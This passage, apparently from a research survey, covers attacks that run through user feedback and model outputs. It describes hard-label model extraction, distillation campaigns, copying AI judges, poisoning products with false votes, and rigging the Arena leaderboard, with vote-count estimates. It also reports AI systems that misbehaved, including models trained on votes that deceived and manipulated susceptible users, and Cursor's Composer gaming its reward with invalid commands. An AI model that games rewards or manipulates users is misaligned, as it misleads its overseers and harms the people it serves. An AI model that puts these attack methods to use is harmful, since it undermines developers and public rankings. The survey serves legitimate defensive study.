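A refusal, like a classifier's label, shows the attacker which side of a boundary a request falls on. It is most useful near that boundary. Further away, the model refuses every slight variation, so the attacker can't tell which came closest to being accepted. A comparison can show progress even when both options are far from the boundary, provided the model answers and can distinguish between them.

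An attacker sees a refusal or comparison immediately and can use it to choose the next query. A user's vote returns nothing, so the attacker would have to vote, wait for an updated model and look for a change in its behaviour before choosing the next vote. None of the boundary-finding experiments tested this loop. The user-only attack by Hilel and colleagues comes closer, but they did not use the measured change to choose further votes, and they did not run the attack through a live product.

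Such a loop would be slow. If each update gave the attacker one useful observation, collecting 100 would take about three weeks with updates every five hours and more than eight years with monthly updates. An attacker could save time by voting on many unrelated topics at once and checking them all after each update.

Measuring the change would be fairly easy. If a planted answer rose from 5% to 10% of replies, asking each version about 430 questions would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 questions per version. Showing that the votes caused the change would be harder, because developers alter many other things between versions. The attacker could compare topics that received votes with similar ones that didn't, ideally choosing at random which ones to vote on.

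An attacker who only wants to find the current model's decision boundary has no reason to use a voting loop, because direct questions give faster and clearer answers. The loop would be more useful for learning how the developer handles feedback, such as which votes its filters discard and how many votes it takes to shift an answer. That knowledge could make a later poisoning attack easier.

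## Copying a model from its choices

An attacker who wants to copy a model from its choices may have one of three aims. The most ambitious is to recover the model's parameters. A less demanding aim is to match its behaviour without necessarily matching its parameters. The narrowest is to copy only its preferences, meaning its judgments of which outputs are better, but not its ability to produce those outputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) further distinguishes copies of behaviour that agree with the original on ordinary inputs from those that also agree on inputs designed to cause mistakes.

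### Finding neurons from folds in the boundary

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the parameters of a simple kind of network from its top labels alone. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's scores change linearly as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its decision boundary is flat except for folds where a neuron switches.

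The attack uses these folds to find the neurons:

1. A binary search between two inputs with different labels finds a point on the boundary.
2. The attacker moves along the boundary in a straight line until the labels show that it has turned away, which locates a fold.
3. More binary searches measure how the boundary tilts on each side of the fold. Each side takes one search fewer than the number of inputs.
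4. The two tilts give the fold's direction. The fold lies in the surface on which one neuron switches.
5. The attacker finds other folds from the same neuron and combines them to get the whole surface, which gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor.

In three dimensions, a fold is a line and the neuron's switching surface is a plane. It takes two different lines to fix the plane, because the plane could still rotate around just one.

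The sign of the common factor determines on which side of the surface the neuron is active. The factor's size doesn't matter, because a change in the next layer can cancel it out. To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues follow the boundary away from the fold in both directions. An active neuron passes changes on to later layers, so the next fold from a later neuron usually comes sooner on the active side. In the third layer of their test network, later neurons changed faster on the active side in about 82% of cases for a typical neuron and 59% for the hardest one. The attack therefore takes a majority vote over many folds.

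Once the attacker knows a layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the next.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. It has 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. The previous label-only attack had handled at most four neurons. The test showed that the parts of the attack work, but it did not show that an outsider could carry it out, because the program calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's parameters, did not match folds to neurons, and started each layer with perfect copies of the earlier ones. The paper does not report the total number of queries.

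### Neurons that almost never switch

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the work the attack takes grows only as a power of the network's size, not exponentially. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo objected that this is true only if every neuron switches often enough for the attacker to find its folds. They trained 20-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and found that the neurons least likely to switch in each layer became exponentially less likely to do so with depth.

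The number of folds the attack finds for a neuron is roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. A neuron active on all but one input in a million therefore yields about 250,000 times fewer folds than one active on half of inputs.

An attacker can ignore neurons that are almost always off, because they add nothing to the output. But missing a neuron that is almost always on makes the estimates for every later layer wrong. Ito and colleagues propose recovering these neurons indirectly. An always-active neuron just passes on its weighted total, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the attacker can estimate the merged weights from that layer's folds. The copy matches the original as long as these neurons stay on, so the attacker reproduces the network's behaviour on almost all inputs without recovering its exact parameters.

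### Faster attacks in 2026

Matching folds to neurons was a major bottleneck. With a million folds, comparing every pair would take about 500 billion tests. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the direction of a neuron's weights from each fold and groups the folds whose estimates agree. Sorting 2,000 folds this way took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the old method.

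Chen and colleagues also attacked a network with the same layout as the 2024 network. In about 10.5 hours they recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but not the neurons' signs. They estimate that the old method would have needed 94 years for the first layer alone, though Carlini and colleagues had expected the matching to take weeks. The new attack still used the network's internal slopes to find the folds.

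*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gives a more efficient way to recover the signs. A neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's tilt only on the side where the neuron is active, so the tilt there tends to line up more closely with those weights, in the same or the opposite direction. The attacker has already measured the tilt on both sides, so the comparison needs no new queries. With 50 folds per neuron, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the older method.

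Ito and colleagues used this improvement to carry out what they believe is the first attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels from start to finish. Carlini and colleagues had already added a label-only demonstration to a later version of their paper, but it targeted an artificial network with specially arranged weights. The table shows the label-only results on trained networks.

| Attack | Target | Queries | Result |
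|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion for the third layer | First two layers and 26 neurons of the third, without signs |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, a small image network | 2.1 billion | The convolutional layers, with about 2,550 weights |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | Same label as the original on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of test inputs |
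| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) |

The test inputs in the last two rows were random noise. The attack did not recover neurons that almost never activate on noise, and some of these could matter for real images.

The six-layer network has about 14,100 parameters, only 544 more than the four-layer one. But copying it took 20 times as many queries because Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many folds. They found no always-active neurons in either network, so these tests don't show how much harder such neurons would make an attack on a much deeper network.

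By a rough estimate, copying the whole 935,370-parameter network from labels might take trillions of queries. Each fold in the 784-input networks took about 265,000 queries. If the number of queries per fold grows in proportion to the number of inputs, a fold in the larger network, which has 3,072 inputs, would take about a million. Carlini and colleagues found that later layers can require millions of folds.

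All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the network's layers. Keeping this secret may not protect a model for long. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers the layout of an image network's convolutional layers from labels alone. The zeros in a recovered list of weights show which part of the image a neuron takes as input, and this reveals how the layer is built. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers the layout of fully connected networks, but its method needs numerical outputs.

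### The gap between these networks and a language model

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 500,000 times as large as the networks that Ito and colleagues copied end to end, and about 7,500 times as large as Carlini and colleagues' network, which no one has yet copied from labels alone. Copying a model of that size would take a theoretical minimum of about 110 billion one-bit answers, and probably far more in practice, because the attacks on small networks need many times their own minimum.

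The method also doesn't transfer directly to language models. It assumes that the attacker can submit any numbers as inputs and change them in very small steps, and that the network calculates with high precision. Text can't be changed in such small steps. Most current language models also use smooth functions in place of the on-off switch, so their boundaries curve and have no sharp folds.

Attackers have had more success with a language model's final layer. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about copying AI judges, summarises an attack that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2024. The attack works because the final layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If there are 4,096 internal numbers and 100,000 tokens, every possible list of scores lies in a 4,096-dimensional part of a 100,000-dimensional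 space. After collecting about 4,096 varied lists, the attacker finds that each new list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals how many internal numbers there are, and the lists together determine the final layer, except for an unknown mixing of those numbers.

The attack needs numerical scores, but an attacker can measure them from top-token answers alone if the service lets customers add a chosen amount to any token's score. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest addition that makes a token the top answer, which is the gap between its score and the original top token's. Without control over the scores, the attacker can't make this measurement. At 20 answers per score, measuring 4,096 full lists in the example would take about 8 billion answers. Finding only the number of internal values would take about 340 million, because about 4,100 tokens from each list would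 be enough. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the 2024 research to make the attack harder.

### Why copying behaviour usually requires text

An attacker can train a model to match a language model's behaviour by using that language model's answers as training data. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) cites recent work in which researchers cloned capable language models using only instructions and the models' responses.

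With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer could carry up to 8,300 bits. Real text carries less because it is fairly predictable, but even at one bit per token the answer would carry 500 times as much information as a choice between two options.

A written answer also shows the attacker's model how to do something it can't yet do, whereas a choice, like an upvote, can only select from answers that already exist. Suppose the attacker's model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, and the target always recognises a correct solution. If the attacker submits eight independent attempts, the chance that the target finds a correct one is 83%. If the attacker's model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.8%. Choices are therefore useful for making an existing ability more reliable, but much less useful for teaching a new one.

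Reported campaigns to copy models mostly collected text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, which produced training examples of step-by-step thinking.

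In September 2026, the NSA and two other US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions, MeriTalk reported. That is roughly a thousand tokens per interaction, far more than a choice or ranking alone would need.

### A grader can train another model

An attacker can use a target model's grades or rankings to help train their own model, even if the target never writes an answer. The attacker's model writes several answers to each prompt, the target picks the best, and the attacker trains their model to make that answer more likely. Here the target acts as a reward model. The attacker can also train a separate reward model on the target's saved choices, then use it to grade any number of further answers without querying the target again.

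Anthropic reports a case of the first kind, in which DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria) in some of its exchanges. Claude thus acted as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say how many grading tasks there were or whether they produced scores or rankings. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, with just over 150,000 exchanges, so these tasks made up less than 1% of the traffic from all three campaigns.

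Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's use of Claude as quite small by the standards of language-model training. That is fair for text, but 150,000 gradings would be a lot of data for copying a judge. Sun and colleagues used budgets of about 300 and 2,000 queries on targets that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a specialised reward model.

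The attacker asks the target model to score answers one at a time, then converts the scores into comparisons and rankings. If one answer gets an 8 and another a 6, the first counts as the winner. The attacker can compare each score with many others, which makes good use of each query. The attacker chooses answers that differ from those already scored, that might expose the target's biases, or for which the copy's predictions are uncertain.

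| Task | Best accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | 73.3% |
| Choosing between two answers | 87.0% |
| Ranking several answers | 71.6% |

On average, the targets' own scores agreed with their direct comparisons 88.7% of the time, so 87% may be close to the limit for a copy that learns from scores. The attack did not produce all of the 87% agreement, because capable models often choose the same answer anyway and the copy started from a model already trained on language. That earlier training probably also explains why so few queries were enough.

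A copy with 87% accuracy could still be a poor training signal. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce answers that score highly, so it could steer the attacker's model towards answers that the copy overrates.

### How many comparisons would copy a judge?

No published experiment appears to measure how many comparisons an attacker would need to copy a judge using comparisons alone. If the judge is consistent, the attacker may not need many more comparisons than scores. Ordering four answers takes four scores or at most five well-chosen comparisons, and ordering ten takes ten scores or at most 22 comparisons. An attacker who can ask for a full ranking needs only one query to order either set.

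Comparisons may even reveal preferences that scores don't show. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language models as judges of written descriptions from a simulated landing task. Both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them separately. The stronger judge gave so many descriptions a score of 0 or 9 that about half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions directly, only 2.7% tied. An attacker would therefore get more usable comparisons from such a judge by asking for rankings than by converting its scores.

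These results suggest that an attacker could copy much of a judge's behaviour with a few thousand comparisons. Someone would still have to test this on a judge that returns only choices, by measuring how often the copy's choices matched the judge's before and after training.

### Ranked lists from recommender systems

Attacks on recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, already use rankings to copy a model. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes several earlier methods. In one, the attacker submits invented histories of user activity, collects the system's recommendations and trains a copy to rank the items in the same order. A later version adds a small amount of real user data to make the attack more efficient.

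The paper criticises these methods because a ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than the next. It argues that losing this information often makes the copies unstable or too closely fitted to the collected examples. Its own method is designed to estimate the missing differences by assuming that users pay less attention to items further down a list.

A recommender's output reveals much more per query than a judge's choice between two answers. An ordered list of ten items from a catalogue of 10,000 can carry up to 133 bits, because it shows which items the system selected as well as their order. The attacker also doesn't have to supply the options. Successful copying of recommenders shows that rankings can transfer preferences, but copying a judge that only compares pairs would probably take more queries.

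## What has happened in products that learn from user feedback

Spammers have cast false votes to mislead email filters since at least 2011, but no one appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which coordinated votes steered a language model. The clearest failures so far came from honest users, whose votes rewarded models for flattering them and for saying goodbye too early.

### What a rating allows a company to do

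A user who presses a feedback button usually gives the company the whole conversation along with the vote. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, rating one answer in a personal ChatGPT account allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for personal Claude accounts, and the business edition of that page extends it to companies whose conversations Anthropic otherwise doesn't train on.

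| Product | Without a rating | After a rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Claude, personal accounts | Anthropic trains on conversations if the user allows it | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Claude, business accounts | No training by default | Same as for personal accounts, but team administrators can switch the buttons off |
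| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | GitHub trains on prompts and accepted or edited suggestions unless the user opts out | GitHub trains on the rating too, with the same opt-out |

The Copilot policy took effect on 24 April 2026, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub had already trained models on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that users accepted more suggestions as a result.

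Google attaches the conversation to any rating in its Gemini apps. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* says that trained staff review the feedback, and that Google keeps it for up to three years and uses it to develop machine-learning technology. For Gemini Notebook, a research tool, Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says that Google will not train its main models directly on a user's content unless the user gives feedback. For workplace and school accounts, Google will not do so even if the user gives feedback.

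Under these rules, anyone with a chatbot account can be a prompting voter, who supplies the prompts as well as the vote. The rules don't show how much the votes matter, because a company that is allowed to train on a conversation can also discard it. The evidence that companies do train on feedback comes from their own technical accounts.

Some of the privacy protections could also make false votes harder to trace. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. A company can look for suspicious accounts before it removes the link between votes and users, but afterwards it can't easily tell whether a hundred similar votes came from a hundred people or from one. Trust scores, which give less weight to votes from users with a poor record, also depend on that link.

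### Hearts for saying goodbye

The team behind Meta's AI characters avoided training directly on predicted thumbs-ups because it feared this would encourage flattery. Another Meta team did train directly on predicted user approval, for the company's general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users can add to a reply, which only about 0.1% of replies get. They trained a classifier to predict hearts, then used its prediction as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

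They compared three versions of the model in a live test, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The gain in hearts came mostly from a more cheerful tone. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

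Because hearts are rare, Meta's team raised their share to 10% of the classifier's million training examples. A thousand false hearts in that dataset would make up 0.1% of all examples but 1% of the positive ones. Han and colleagues did little filtering and kept adversarial examples, relying on the safety reward to counteract votes for harmful answers. That reward would not counteract votes for answers that promote a brand or a harmless-sounding falsehood, although the helpfulness reward might offset some of them.

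The classifier could also influence which model Meta releases. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave, so Han and colleagues recommend it as one of several release checks. An attacker who biased the classifier would then bias both the training and one of the checks meant to catch bad training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

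The best-known failure linked to user votes involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

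Besides the extra reward from thumbs data, the update included changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report a test that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from votes.

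Other accounts put more of the blame on feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But votes in the April update can't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also among the versions that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

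The release tests had mostly looked good. In a live trial, users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model even though some of its expert testers said it felt slightly off. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured the same kind of user approval that the training had rewarded.

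A change that was obvious to the public within two days had passed a leading developer's tests. This is encouraging for an attacker, since a subtler change would presumably have a better chance of passing. But the case doesn't show how many false votes an attack would need. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a small group could hardly match the combined effect of their honest votes.

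### When only some users reward bad behaviour

In a 2024 study with simulated users, Marcus Williams and colleagues found that training on votes can produce harmful behaviour aimed at only a few people. Such behaviour is harder to notice than flattery aimed at everyone.

Researchers trained four open models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, on conversations in settings such as emotional support, travel bookings and political questions. A second language model played the user and rated each conversation. The researchers gave the highest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down, then trained the models on those labels using KTO. Over repeated rounds, the models learned to manipulate users who were easy to please. One model told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Another reasoned its way to recommending methamphetamine to a user whose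 doctors had warned that the drug would be fatal.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users were susceptible. The models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. The harm to susceptible users hardly depended on how common they were. This fits the theory that honest votes counteract bad ones only when both concern the same behaviour, since the votes of the other 98% did not concern how the model treated susceptible users.

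Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding safety training rarely helped much. Using another model to remove harmful examples helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the trained model to talk users out of wanting a booking.

The experiment made susceptible users unusually easy to identify, because their opening messages implied that they were gullible. The models were also small and are now old. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the voters being sincere. A group of fake accounts with a shared profile could, in principle, reward a behaviour that the model would then show only to people with that profile. Williams and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

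### New versions every few hours

Most chatbots change every few weeks or months, but Cursor retrains its coding models on live feedback several times a day. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues described a version of Tab, Cursor's suggestion model. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Cursor described using a similar method on Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor works out the reward from how people respond to Composer's work, usually within an hour. In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Before releasing each version, Cursor checks it for significant losses in quality with a set of tests that includes its own benchmark.

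Composer learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to avoid penalties by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

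Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it. This argument depends on users being honest. An attacker who accepts a bad edit and leaves it in a throwaway project would make the edit look like a success.

Frequent updates could let an attack build on itself. If false feedback makes a rare suggestion slightly more common after one update, the attacker will see it more often and can reward it more often before the next. If each update made the suggestion 10% more likely, it would be nearly 11 times as common after 25 updates, which would take about five days at Composer's fastest pace of one update every five hours. No one has shown that an attacker could sustain that rate, and honest users who rejected the suggestion would make it less common again.

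Fast updates also have a disadvantage for the attacker. Cursor trains almost entirely on feedback about the current version, so false feedback doesn't stay in a permanent dataset and affect every later model. If the attacker stops, honest feedback may undo the damage.

The size of each batch also limits what one person can do. Tab handles about 25 million requests in its shortest cycle, which lasts an hour and a half. Someone who accepted a suggestion every two seconds throughout would produce 2,700 acceptances. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, that would be about 0.1% of the feedback, and it would take nine or ten such accounts to reach 1%. These rough figures ignore any limits or filters that Cursor applies. Large batches would probably stop a lone attacker clicking by hand, but not necessarily a modest number of automated accounts.

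Large batches also give less protection to narrow targets, such as suggestions involving an obscure software library, because few honest programmers will see and reject them. A general benchmark would probably miss such a change too.

### Spammers who vote

Email providers have long asked users to mark messages as spam or not spam, and they use the answers to improve their filters. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of these votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and were using bots to mark incoming spam as legitimate, so the filter took longer to block the addresses sending it. The researchers' new detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that had probably been compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

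Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to shift the boundary that Gmail's filter had learned by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. There were at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say what share of the reports were false or whether any of the attempts succeeded. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and comparing each new filter with the old one before release.

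False ratings can come from ordinary users as well as from bots and criminals. Bursztein also describes a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to push down CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores.

Spammers have several advantages over someone attacking a chatbot. They write the messages that their accounts vote on, so they never have to wait for the right example to appear. They can test an attack by emailing an account of their own, and every message that gets through may earn them money. Someone trying to plant a claim in a chatbot must first get the model to write it, then wait for a new version, and may gain little even if the attack works. Email shows that attackers will organise false votes on a huge scale when it is profitable, but not all of their methods would work on chatbots.

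### How hostile users voted on BlenderBot 3

The most detailed figures on hostile users of a language model come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they describe as relatively arbitrary. By this measure, 26% of the conversations (60,128) were adversarial.

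Users who abused the bot didn't necessarily lie when they rated it. To check, the researchers had paid workers judge some of the same messages. The table shows how often the workers considered the bot's message good:

| User's reaction | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
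| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

A thumbs-up in an adversarial conversation was less informative than one in a standard conversation, but it still tended to indicate a good message. Complaints that a message was off topic or made no sense were about equally informative in both kinds of conversation. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was probably genuine.

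Hostile users also voted less often, reacting to about 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in standard conversations. As a result, adversarial conversations produced only about a fifth of the votes, although they contained 29% of the bot's messages. Few messages received votes even early in the trial. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that, in early data, users liked 4.0% of the largest version's messages and marked about 2.5% as faulty.

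Removing the feedback of users whose votes often contradicted a trained model's predictions raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on paid workers' labels instead raised it to 88.8%, with a quarter as many labels. The comparison favours the workers' labels because workers also labelled the test examples, but it suggests careless or idiosyncratic votes were a bigger problem than sabotage.

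The people in these figures seem to have acted separately, and many probably wanted to provoke the bot rather than change its training. A coordinated group trying to influence the next version could vote much less honestly.

### Why Tay is a different case

Users steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay with text, not ratings, though it often comes up in discussions of false feedback. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Some told it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft hasn't published a detailed technical account, so it is unclear how much of the other offensive content Tay had learned from its conversations. The case is a warning about letting a model reuse its users' words, but it provides no evidence about votes.

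In the BlenderBot 3 trial, users, many of them hostile, did more damage through what they wrote than through their ratings. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of using the trial data to train a smaller version of the bot, and scored the results with a reward model. Training on everything that users had written lowered the score from about 83% to 79%, while training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes raised it to 85%. Both methods made the bot's replies less similar to ones that experts had written.

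### No confirmed attack on a language model

The user-only poisoning attack has worked in a laboratory, but there appears to be no confirmed public case of coordinated votes steering a deployed language model. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that it has never happened, because only the developer can see who voted for what, and a planted falsehood about an obscure topic would look like any other chatbot mistake.

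Developers publish some of the abuse they discover. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert network of Chinese origin that tried to influence the American debate about AI. But influence campaigns have to reach the public, so journalists and researchers can find them too. False votes leave no public trace, and a developer that found some would have good reasons not to disclose them, since a detailed report could embarrass the company and help future attackers.

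Such attacks can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in email. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the detection methods of the time could not identify accounts used for false votes, even though providers were already looking for compromised accounts that sent spam. An AI company that has never looked specifically for coordinated voting could be missing it too.

It is also possible that few people have tried. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can publish it on web pages that the model may read, without creating fake accounts or waiting for the next round of training. Voting on a public leaderboard also brings a quicker reward, because votes directly change a visible score.

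## Vote manipulation on public model rankings

Public leaderboards are the best-studied target for attackers who act mainly through votes, because researchers can measure exactly what a false vote does. The best-known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), publishes its scoring code and part of its voting records. Researchers can therefore add false votes to a copy of those records and recalculate the ranking, without training a model or guessing how a company uses its feedback.

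### From anonymous votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all valid votes together and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Each public model usually has about the same chance of appearing in a comparison.

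An attacker on a public ranking site writes prompts and votes on the answers. To vote for a particular model, the attacker must first work out which answers came from it.

### How a vote between two rivals moves a third model

A false vote can help a model that isn't in the comparison. Suppose people have compared each pair of three models 100 times:

| Pair | Wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 45 to 55 |
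| A against C | 70 to 30 |
| B against C | 68 to 32 |

B has 123 wins in total, A has 115 and C has 62. Bradley-Terry scores rank models by total wins when every pair has met equally often, so B is first. If an attacker turns nine of B's wins over C into losses, B drops to 114 wins and A takes first place. None of those nine votes involved A, and B still wins most of its comparisons with A.

Visitors to a live site can add votes but not change old ones. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations for the same example gives the number of added votes that would put A first:

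| False vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| A over B | 9 |
| C over B | 13 |
| A over C | 30 |

Beating C adds little to A's score because A was already likely to win. Losing to C lowers B's score much more because the loss is unexpected. The attacker therefore gains more by voting against B when A is absent than by voting for A against a weak opponent.

Counting wins against all opponents links these rankings to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. *Leaderboard Hacking*, by Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, builds on an earlier proof that fitting a Bradley-Terry model implicitly ranks options by their Borda count. The Borda count has two well-known weaknesses. Voters can hurt a strong rival by ranking a weak candidate above it, just as in voting for C over B. A faction can also nominate extra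 candidates that beat the rival but lose to the faction's favourite.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that adding copies of existing models to a leaderboard can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking even if people's votes follow the formula exactly.

### How many votes it takes

The simplest attack is to vote only when the target model appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated this attack on about 1.7 million stored votes. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, and moving one from 129th to 125th took 381. But the attacker had to open about 206,000 comparisons to cast the 3,127 votes, because any one model rarely appeared.

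In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this waste by also voting on comparisons between other models. They tested six target models, assuming that the attacker could identify every model. With 20,000 comparisons, voting only for the target raised it by about four places on average, while voting on every comparison raised it by about ten. In another test, 20,000 votes on other models raised the target five or six places even though it never appeared in the comparisons.

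Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes, or under 2% of the total. With up to 10,000 added votes, the largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models rose more than ten. This method recalculates the scores for every vote to find the better choice. A much simpler rule is to vote for the target when it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. It produced rises of up to 15 places and put 15 models in the top five, compared with eight for the first method.

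The same team also tested attacks that need no false votes:

| Attack | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 extra comparisons in the target's best language | 15 places |
| Ten added copies of another model | 15 places |
| Both together | 45 places |

The 45-place rise is exceptional, since only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. Manipulating rankings through the choice of prompts can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through comparisons in Hungarian.

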